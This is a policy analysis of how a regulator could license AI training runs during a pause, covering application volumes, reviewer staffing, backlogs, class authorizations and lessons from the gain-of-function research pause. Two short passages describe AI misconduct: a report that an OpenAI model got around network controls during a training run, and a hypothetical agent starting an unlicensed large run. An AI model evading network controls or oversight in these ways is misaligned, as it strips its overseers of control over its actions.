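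The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 in an average of 62 days, compared with 60 days in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Most of the increase from 38 days therefore came before the 2025 pause. But the average covers only applications BIS has finished processing, so an application stuck since February isn't counted until BIS decides it.

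Companies reported much longer waits in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the think tank CSIS. Of the exporters who answered, 56 percent said their reviews took more than 180 days on average, and 54 percent said they had lost business. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

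The problem apparently continued into the summer. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, and asked whether its leaders were reviewing licenses personally. Even at ten minutes each, one person would need about 5,080 hours to review 30,500 applications, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work.

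### Runs near the frontier

The number of training applications depends mostly on the compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many "notable" models, such as widely cited or state-of-the-art ones, will have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
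| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

These are running totals. The median forecast was about ten such models at the start of 2026, which implies about 20 new ones in 2026 and an average of nearly 70 a year from 2027 to 2029. The forecast assumes no pause and does not count post-training separately.

A count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP would be higher but less certain. Developers often disclose too little to calculate a model's training compute, so Epoch AI looks for candidates partly by comparing benchmark scores with those of models known to exceed the threshold.

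These figures matter most for the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, which would license training runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Even if each of 70 applications took 1,000 hours to review, about 47 people could review them all in a year, assuming each person did 1,500 hours of casework.

Belfield expects only a few companies to carry out frontier runs, each once or twice a year. This estimate is reasonable for final runs if the threshold rises with the frontier. According to Epoch AI, only about three notable models in a typical year have used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. The estimate is less reasonable for a fixed threshold, because more developers cross it every year.

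Final training runs use a minority of research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its rival MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending.

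The experiments don't contradict Belfield if each is much smaller than a frontier run, but they would add many applications if the threshold is low enough to cover them.

### Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban all the runs in the table above. Applications would come from the treaty's middle tier, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where counts of models are poor. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, but fewer than half were notable enough for its forecasts. That total accumulated over several years and excludes unannounced models.

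Another way to estimate demand is to ask how many runs developers could afford. Denain and Wu assume that chips cost $1.50 to $3 an hour and usually achieve 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pre-training. At the middle of both ranges, 10²² FLOP costs about $25,000. (The draft treaty assumes chips about four times as fast, which would make runs cheaper and allow more of them.)

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute other than final runs. If, for illustration, a tenth of that went to training experiments of 10²² FLOP each, it would have paid for about 18,000 runs, nearly half the number of applications BIS processed in 2023. The same money would have paid for only about 180 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Many experiments are probably too small to need approval.

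A pause would also change what training developers do. Those who can't train a frontier model would have less reason to run experiments that prepare for one, but might do more training just below the banned level. A presumption of denial would discourage some applications, and uncertainty about the rules would lead developers to file unnecessary ones.

### AI agents as applicants

AI agents could increase the number of experiments by designing and starting them without waiting for a researcher. Discussing OpenAI's research agents, the newsletter The Rundown AI notes that other organizations would need to pay for repeated runs and enough human oversight to make the results useful.

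The available compute still limits how many training runs AI agents can complete. A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP for research can complete at most 1,000 runs of 10²² FLOP, whether people or agents start them. Agents would increase the number of applications most where a shortage of researchers had left chips idle, or where agents split the same compute into more runs above the threshold.

AI systems might have a larger effect by making applications cheaper to write. In the earlier example, a university lab needed a 67 percent chance of approval to justify a $200,000 application. If an AI system cut the cost to $20,000, a 7 percent chance would be enough. Officials would then receive more weak but well-written applications.

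An agent might also start a large run that no one has applied for. The data center could prevent this by setting its scheduling software to reject any job above the threshold that has no license number.

### How many reviewers

The number of reviewers a regulator needs is

reviewers = applications per year × hours per review ÷ working hours per reviewer

Every assumption in the table below is illustrative. The table is based on an average run that uses 5 × 10²² FLOP and costs $125,000, and on reviewers who each do 1,500 hours of casework a year. The assumed spending on runs in the draft treaty's middle tier ranges from about a third of MiniMax's yearly research compute budget to all of OpenAI's research compute budget for 2024.

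| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on these runs | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Applications per year | 400 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Hours per review | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Reviewers needed | 11 | 213 | 4,267 |

The middle case would need about as many reviewers as there are positions in BIS's entire licensing division. The regulator probably couldn't staff the high case, because it would need thousands of people who understand AI training, which may be a large share of everyone who does.

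Even 40 hours is much longer than BIS can spend on an application. If all 218 people in its licensing division had each spent 1,500 hours in 2023 doing nothing but reviewing applications, they would have had under nine hours for each one. Someone reviewing a training run would have to examine code, data and security plans, so nine hours seems too little for anything but a routine run.

### How a backlog grows

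Little's law is a result from the study of queues. It relates the number of cases waiting or under review to how fast they arrive and how long they take:

cases pending = arrival rate × average time in the system

Little's law gives about 3,950 applications pending at a time for BIS in 2023 (37,943 applications × 38 days ÷ 365 days). The 2025 figures give about 5,180, even though BIS processed fewer applications. The 2025 number is probably too low, because Little's law assumes a stable queue and the official average processing time leaves out applications that are still pending.

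Suppose a training regulator in the middle case initially takes 30 days on average to process an application, so it has about 329 pending. It then loses a fifth of its reviewers, roughly the proportion that left BIS's licensing division, and can finish only 3,200 of the 4,000 applications that arrive each year. If it takes them in order, a new applicant's wait in years is the number pending divided by 3,200.

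| Time since the staff left | Applications pending | Wait for a new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 329 | 38 days |
| 1 year | 1,129 | 129 days |
| 2 years | 1,929 | 220 days |
| 3 years | 2,729 | 311 days |

A tenth as many applications would be pending in the low case and ten times as many in the high case, but the waits would be the same. A small agency that loses two of its 11 reviewers would therefore have nearly as bad a problem as a large one that loses hundreds.

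Replacing the missing staff after a year would stop the backlog from growing but would not reduce it. The regulator would again finish 4,000 applications a year, so a new applicant would still wait about 103 days. To cut the backlog to its original 329 applications within another year, the regulator would have to finish 4,800, which would take a fifth more reviewers than it had at the start.

A regulator also needs some spare capacity, because applications arrive unevenly and waits grow long when reviewers are almost always busy. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and one team handles them one at a time, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). If the team can finish 100 cases a month, that average is about a day and a half when 80 arrive each month and a full month when 99 do.

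### Reducing the load

Raising the approval threshold saves the most work. If three-quarters of the applications in the middle case are for runs below 10²³ FLOP, raising the threshold to that level would cut applications from 4,000 to 1,000 and the reviewers needed from 213 to 53. But developers could then do much larger runs without review. If the regulator later lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, it would receive those applications again, and probably more.

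A regulator could still review small runs to some extent by licensing a whole research program. For example, a laboratory testing which mixture of scientific data works best could apply once for up to 40 runs in a year, with no run above 2 × 10²² FLOP and a total limit of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The license would specify the data center, the permitted data and training methods, and any existing models the laboratory could start from. The laboratory would log each run and keep the resulting models on site. It would need a separate license to train a larger model on the best mixture.

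Suppose that three-quarters of the 4,000 runs belong to programs of 20 runs each. The regulator would then receive 150 program applications and 1,000 individual ones. Even if each program application took 300 hours to review, the regulator would need only 83 reviewers instead of 213.

Program licenses suit research because scientists often choose the next experiment after seeing the last result. But this flexibility also makes the plan harder to judge in advance, and any flaw an official misses in the plan will carry into every run. The regulator could require the laboratory to stop after the first five runs and report any unexpected abilities. The laboratory should need an amendment to change its data source or training method, but not to reorder the runs. If every small change needed an amendment, program licenses would save much less work.

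Fees could pay for more reviewers but would not increase the number of qualified people available to hire. If an hour of review costs $150, an 80-hour review costs $12,000. Charging this as a flat fee would increase the cost of a 10²² FLOP run by nearly half, but that of a 10²⁴ FLOP run by only about 0.5 percent. A fee of 10 percent of the computing cost would raise about the same total amount, and would charge the smallest runs $2,500 and the largest $250,000. The regulator should collect the fee whether or not it approves the application, so that it has no financial incentive to approve.

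A priority queue would speed up urgent medical or safety work but delay all other applications. If the understaffed regulator handled 1,000 priority applications a year immediately, then after a year a new applicant in the ordinary queue would wait about 187 days instead of 129. An informal priority queue is worse. Some exporters told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out the status of their applications, and smaller companies are less able to afford this. A training regulator should publish its criteria for priority and let every applicant see where its application stands.

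Automated screening can remove routine work. In October 2024, BIS introduced a tool that checks the foreign parties named in applications against government intelligence. *BIS Touts Automated Screening Tool in Use Since October 2024* (Miller, 2025), a freight company's notice, reports that BIS used the tool to review 17,500 applications in less than six months. That is close to the normal pace, and the official processing time didn't fall in 2025, so the tool may have improved the checks without making decisions much faster.

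Software could also check a training application's arithmetic, find missing documents and compare the code with a list of approved methods. It could return incomplete applications the same day. If 13 percent of training applications ended without a decision, as at BIS in 2023, that would be 520 applications in the middle case. Staff would still have to judge what the trained model might be able to do, which is the hard part of the review.

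CSIS recommends letting career staff decide more routine cases. For training licenses, senior officials could decide only disputes and runs that come close to being banned, and check a random sample of the rest.

### Delay, routine approval and broader classes

A regulator that has too many applications and can't hire more people can let applicants wait, spend less time on each case or exempt more activities. There is some evidence that BIS has done all three.

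The 2025 backlog is an example of delay, but routine approval is harder to prove. The Bureau of Industry and Security accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications, citing more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, compared with 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. This is one administration's criticism of its predecessor, and the number of approvals doesn't show how carefully officials read the applications.

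A training regulator could slip into routine approval without anyone deciding to relax the rules. If applications in the middle case doubled to 8,000 and the staff stayed the same, reviewers could still meet their deadlines by spending 40 hours on each application instead of 80. Suppose one run in 100 is dangerous, and the shorter reviews catch 30 percent of these instead of 50 percent. Officials would then approve 56 dangerous runs a year, compared with 40 if the regulator had hired enough reviewers to keep spending 80 hours on each application.

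Outsiders would notice a delay much sooner than a drop in quality, because applicants complain about waiting but not about easy approvals. If the regulator published only its processing times, it would have a strong reason to keep them short by reading applications less carefully. It should also publish the average hours spent on each review, and have independent experts repeat a sample of reviews to see what the original reviewers missed.

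In fiscal year 2023, American companies exported $18.2 billion of goods under license exceptions, which cover broad classes of exports, and $8.5 billion under individual licenses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. A training regulator would probably have to rely on general authorizations too, at least in the middle and high cases. It would do better to write them before a backlog forms, because officials who are a year behind will be tempted to exempt the most common kinds of training run in the queue, even if some are dangerous.

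## Which training runs could be permitted by class

To write a general authorization before a backlog of applications forms, a regulator has to decide which kinds of training run to cover. The choice depends on how often such runs are dangerous, how much harm one could do, and how many additional dangerous runs officials would stop by reviewing applications rather than auditing developers afterwards.

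### When review is worth its cost

The earlier comparison of review with standing permission assumed that nobody checks a run permitted by class. If inspectors audit such runs, review deserves credit only for the extra dangerous runs it stops. For a given class, let

- *q* be the share of runs that are dangerous (not the officials' success rate, as in the earlier formula)
- *H* be the harm from one dangerous run that goes ahead
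- *r* be the share of dangerous runs that officials would stop by reviewing applications
- *a* be the share that auditors would stop in time under a general authorization
- *c* be the average cost of review and delay per run.

The expected harm per run is *q* × *H* × (1 − *a*) under a general authorization and *q* × *H* × (1 − *r*) under individual review, which also costs *c*. Review is therefore worth its cost when

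*q* × *H* × (*r* − *a*) > *c*

Suppose review and delay cost $2 million per run, one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and officials would stop 60 percent of dangerous runs while auditors would stop 10 percent. Review then prevents one extra dangerous run for every 20,000 applications, at a cost of $40 billion. It is worthwhile only if a dangerous run would do more than $40 billion of harm. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *q* for any class of training run.

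The share of dangerous runs would also rise once developers read the rule. Suppose a class has 10,000 runs a year, one of them dangerous, and nine more developers reshape dangerous projects to fit it. About one run in 1,000 is now dangerous, so the break-even harm falls to $4 billion. But those developers would also make their applications look harmless. If that cut *r* − *a* from 0.5 to 0.1, the break-even harm would go back up to $20 billion. A regulator should therefore estimate *q* from all the runs that developers could fit under the rule's wording, including those it didn't have in mind when it wrote the rule.

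Dividing a class of training runs can save a lot of review work. Suppose 10,000 biology runs a year include one dangerous run, which is almost certainly among the 500 that use data on viruses. At $50,000 per review, reviewing every run would cost $500 million a year. Reviewing only the 500 would cost $25 million and be almost as likely to catch the dangerous run. The division works only if inspectors can tell which runs use virus data.

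The regulator can also make audits more effective by requiring a developer to keep its finished model sealed until an independent laboratory has tested it. The laboratory examines the model itself, whereas a license reviewer sees only a plan. Auditors might therefore stop more dangerous runs than reviewers would, in which case a general authorization with a compulsory test would be cheaper and safer than prior review. This depends on the test detecting the danger, the developer keeping the model sealed, and nothing going wrong during training.

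The formula compares two ways of permitting runs, but sometimes the regulator should prohibit them instead. If one run in 100 would cause $1 trillion of harm and officials would catch 60 percent of those, the average licensed run would still have an expected harm of about $4 billion, which is more than all but a few models would be worth to society.

### Rules, standards and liability

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. Officials settle the content of a rule before people act, and the content of a standard afterwards. "Use at most 10²² FLOP" is a rule, and "do not train an unreasonably dangerous model" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Rules therefore suit activities that many people repeat. If a class authorization costs $3 million to research and write, and saves a $12,000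 review each time a developer uses it, it pays for itself after 250 runs. Developers might easily reach that number with medical fine-tuning, but not with a kind of run that only three companies attempt.

Kaplow separates the choice of how detailed a law is from the choice of when its content is decided. An authorization for "specialised scientific models" is published in advance, but it still works partly as a standard because developers have to guess how an inspector will later read "specialised". The sample weather authorization leaves less to guess because it limits the data and outputs.

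Environmental law also uses both general and case-by-case permits. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2014) conclude that general permits can deal with many complex problems under certain conditions. In *General Permits*, Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016) agree in theory but reply that agencies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers often abuse them. Legal Planet's *Of Pipelines, Protests, and General Permits* (2016) describes a general permit that covers too much. It makes sense for a neighborhood power line with one pole in a wetland, but it also covers an oil pipeline hundreds of miles long, which is not a small-scale activity. Similarly, an authorization for "fine-tuning" written with hospitals in mind could cover months of reinforcement learning at a frontier company.

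A government could instead let developers train freely and make them pay for any harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors that determine whether this is better than regulating in advance. Two of them probably favor liability for AI training, since developers know more about their models than officials do, and liability involves the courts only when someone sues. The other two, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm and whether anyone would sue, strongly favor regulation for the worst outcomes.

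Suppose a company worth $100 million plans a run with a one in 10,000 chance of causing $40 billion of harm. The expected harm to society is $4 million, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10,000. It would refuse to spend $50,000 on a precaution that removed the risk. Liability works much better for a driving system, because crashes are visible, investigators can usually trace them to a vehicle, and insurers can cover them.

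Shavell developed the argument mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) and found that using liability and regulation together is generally best. A class authorization could therefore require insurance, and developers could remain liable for harm even if they met every condition.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

Expected-cost reasoning treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million. An insurer can reason this way about house fires because the premiums from thousands of undamaged houses pay for the few that burn. Humanity can't average its losses over many extinctions, so economists and philosophers disagree about whether the method applies to extinction risk.

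Suppose an official values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million. Human extinction would then be an $80 quadrillion harm, before counting future generations. With *c* at $2 million and *r* − *a* at 0.5, review would be worthwhile for any run with more than a one in 20 billion chance of causing extinction. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so an official with even a slight worry about weather models would have to review all of them. Critics call this fanaticism, because a tiny and perhaps invented probability outweighs everything else. Defenders reply that even a small chance of extinction is very important, and that officials should think harder about the probability.

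A government could cap the risk instead of pricing the harm. If it tolerated a one-in-a-million chance of irreversible catastrophe each year from a class of 5,000 runs, each run could carry a chance of at most one in 5 billion. A safety record could not establish that the chance was this low. Even 50,000 runs without a catastrophe would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the chance was below about one in 17,000 per run.

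Both approaches therefore depend on whether someone can explain why a model could not cause a catastrophe, which is much easier for a small weather model than for a new general-purpose one.

A strict ceiling also leaves out the harm from delay, such as deaths among patients waiting for a medicine, whereas the formula includes that harm in *c*. A ceiling is therefore easier to defend for the few classes that could plausibly cause a catastrophe than for training in general.

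### A pause on virus research

The United States has already had to define a class of research for a pause. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. government (2014) stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The pause covered projects on influenza and on the viruses that cause the respiratory diseases MERS and SARS, if the projects were "reasonably anticipated" to make these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, through the respiratory route. The government restricted only federal funding and asked other researchers to stop voluntarily.

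The definition covered work to adapt the MERS virus to infect mice, because mice are mammals. Scientists were doing this work to test vaccines and drugs, and they argued that their changes would probably make the virus worse only for mice, according to NPR's *NIH allows restart of MERS research that had been questioned* (2014). Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of earlier bird flu experiments, accepted their argument. After two months the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let five MERS studies and two influenza studies resume, as CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reported.

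In a November FAQ, the U.S. government (2014) said that the NIH had initially identified 18 projects that might be affected, but that the number could change. In December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins said that the pause had stopped 21 studies and that 10 of them had later received funding through individual exemptions (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). This suggests that the class included a lot of work that officials would not have stopped if they had looked at each project first. It doesn't prove that the 10 studies were safe, because the NIH was judging research that it funded.

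Officials could correct a broad definition project by project because there were only 21. If a training pause stopped 4,000 runs and half deserved an exemption, the regulator would have to find those 2,000 among its applications, despite the staffing problems already described.

The formal test for an exception was also a poor way to correct the definition, because it required the head of the funding agency to find that the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. A harmless experiment would fail that test if it had no urgent purpose, even though a dangerous but urgent one could pass. An exemption from a training pause should depend on how dangerous the run is, as well as on the need for it.

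Other parts of the definition were clearer. The pause did not cover work on isolated genes or computer models, because neither produced a virus that could reproduce. A laboratory can usually tell before an experiment whether it will make a live virus. Predicting whether a modified virus will be more harmful is much harder, just as it is hard to predict what a new AI model will be able to do.

The government planned to finish within a year, but the pause lasted more than three. Meanwhile, its advisers proposed a narrower class. The NSABB Working Group's 2016 draft *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* concluded that only a small subset of this research needed extra oversight, namely work that could create a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The review system that replaced the pause in 2017 used a similar definition.

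Virologist Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu experiments had helped start the controversy, doubted that a numerical comparison of risks and benefits would settle anything. He told NPR it would still come down to "a judgment call by someone, somewhere." He was partly right. The government's contractor produced a 1,000-page assessment but could estimate only relative risks, because too much information about laboratory accidents was missing. But a training regulator that can't calculate *q* may still be able to tell when one class is far more dangerous than another, and review the more dangerous class first.

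### When the class is too narrow

By contrast, officials could leave risky projects out of the 2017 system, because it still depended on whether a funding agency "reasonably anticipated" that research would involve an enhanced pathogen. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found no standard for interpreting those words, so agencies could apply them inconsistently and the health department could not be sure it was seeing every project it should.

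One disputed case involved grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH decided that the research didn't need the extra review, but it required the non-profit to report certain results as a condition of the funding. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), a progress report showing virus growth above the specified level arrived late, and the NIH did not follow up until nearly two years after the report was due. EcoHealth disputes that the report was late and that the experiment showed enhanced growth, and the auditors did not assess the science. But a check made two years late would add nothing to *a*.

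The 2017 system also exempted disease surveillance. Inglesby objected that the reason for creating a new strain doesn't change its risks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Another expert, Marc Lipsitch, criticised the requirement to show that no safer method could answer the scientific question. Researchers could always meet it by asking a question that only the dangerous experiment could answer. An AI developer could likewise define its project so narrowly that only the model it already wanted to train would do.

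The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) combines prohibition, review and self-classification. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and sends potentially dangerous projects to an independent body, which should normally respond within 90 days. Other researchers state in writing that their work is in neither group, and the body may audit up to 25 percent of those statements each year. If it recognised half of the false statements it audited, it would catch at most 12.5 percent of all false statements.

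Researchers must also stop and notify officials within 24 hours if their work unexpectedly becomes dangerous. A scientist who fails to recognise and report this can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to write detailed guidance, so there is little evidence yet of how well the policy works.

### Sorting training runs

The table below applies the same reasoning to AI training. It leaves out safety research, which can involve several of these kinds of run, and assumes that developers have not split runs to stay under a limit. Trusted status might shorten the procedure for a run but would not make the run less dangerous.

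| Training run | What inspectors can observe before and during the run | Likely abilities | Can a mistake be reversed? | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, below 10²² FLOP | Planned compute, then chip logs | Weak at present | Not after publication, but the harm is probably small | Class (contested) |
| Weather model | Data and form of outputs, then logs | Weather forecasts | Usually, by withdrawing the model | Class |
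| Protein model | Whether the data include viruses or toxins, then sample designs | Predicting or designing proteins, some perhaps harmful | Not after publication, though someone would still have to make the protein | Class without virus or toxin data, otherwise individual review (contested) |
| Driving system | Starting model, sensor data and simulator, then driving tests | Controlling a vehicle | The maker can disable the system but can't undo a crash | Class, unless it starts from a general-purpose model |
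| Medical fine-tuning | Starting model and data, then test scores | Those of the starting model, plus medical skills | Yes, if the model stays private | Class for listed starting models, otherwise individual review (contested) |
| Post-training of a model that predates the pause | Starting model and added compute, then test scores | Possibly well beyond the starting model | Yes, if the new version stays private | Class for small changes with a compulsory test, otherwise individual review (contested) |
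| Distillation (training on another model's answers) | The source model and amount of data, then test scores | Some of the source model's abilities at lower cost | Very hard after publication | Individual review if the source model is above the limit, except for narrow labels (contested) |
| Reinforcement learning for autonomous agents | Tasks, tools and network access, then rewards and actions | Long tasks, including writing software and perhaps hacking | Not if the agent does harm during training | Individual review (contested) |
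| New general-purpose pre-training | Compute, data and code, then checkpoint tests | Broad and hard to predict | Only while the parameters stay secure | Individual review with a presumption of denial, or a ban above the limit (contested) |

A class authorization that expires each year is a reasonable compromise for small models. Exempting them altogether would avoid bureaucracy, but if algorithms improve quickly, any standing permission will soon cover capable models. Before renewing the authorization, the regulator could pay a skilled team to train the strongest model it can within the limit, then test the result.

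**Protein models.** The formula can give very different results for weather and protein models, even though both are scientific tools. Suppose review costs $50,000 per run and *r* − *a* is 0.5. If one in 10 million weather runs is dangerous, review is worthwhile only when the harm exceeds $1 trillion. If one in 10,000 protein runs using virus or toxin data is dangerous, the threshold falls to $1 billion, and a pandemic could easily cost more than that.

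The rival view has official support in the United States. The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organization of concern. The policy applies once a researcher plans to create the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will set up a group to monitor AI in biology. This approach makes sense if officials can reliably control the laboratory work. In June, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and others called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would help officials do so.

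A class authorization for most protein models would be much easier to justify if screening worked well everywhere. But people who buy from a supplier that doesn't screen could get a published model, and screening software might miss a completely new design. The policy also governs federal research money, so it is weak evidence that the models themselves are safe.

**Medical fine-tuning.** The word "medical", as used in the draft treaty's exception, can describe very different models, so some critics would require individual review of every medical run. A list of approved starting models would identify most of the easy cases, and the regulator could exclude from the class any run that uses data on poisons or infectious agents. A hospital that wanted to use an unlisted model would apply for an individual license.

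**Post-training of older models.** Developers can fairly argue that they need to correct faults quickly. If users find a way to make a model give instructions for a weapon, a 30-day license review would delay the fix. The argument against a standing permission is that post-training has become an important source of new abilities, so the permission could undermine the pause. A compulsory test of the new version addresses both concerns better than a license application would. The developer could make the change at once, but could replace the faulty version only after a laboratory confirmed that general ability had not risen by more than a set amount.

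**Distillation.** Permitting distillation by class is more reasonable when the source model is already public, because the danger depends on who can use the new model as well as how capable it is. If the source model runs only in a guarded data center, its owner can block harmful requests, but a distilled copy could run on an ordinary computer with no such protection. Defenders of distillation would permit it by class because it gives hospitals and small companies cheaper tools, and they point out that the new model usually can't do much that the source model couldn't.

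**Autonomous agents.** If an agent causes harm while it is learning, a test after training would come too late. This worry is realistic because an OpenAI model got around network controls during a training run in September 2026. Inspectors can see which tools an agent will have, but they can't predict every way it will use them.

Developers could reasonably object to individual review of harmless agents, such as one that learns to move a simulated robot arm, isn't built on a general-purpose model and has no network connection. A regulator could sort training environments by risk, as Anthropic did in August, and authorize runs that use only environments on a published low-risk list. Training on several harmless environments together might still produce a more general agent, so the authorization should also limit the starting model and the total compute.

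**New general-purpose models.** People disagree most about this row, mainly over whether a ban should start as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold Scher and colleagues propose.

Even a cautious regulator could permit by class pre-training runs that exactly repeat a published run below the ban. Researchers sometimes retrain a model with different random starting values to learn how much of its behavior is due to chance. Inspectors could compare the code and data with the published versions, and the original model would already be available to test. The new model might still differ from the original in some unexpected way, so the developer should test it before release. Any change to the data, the method or the amount of compute would require a license.
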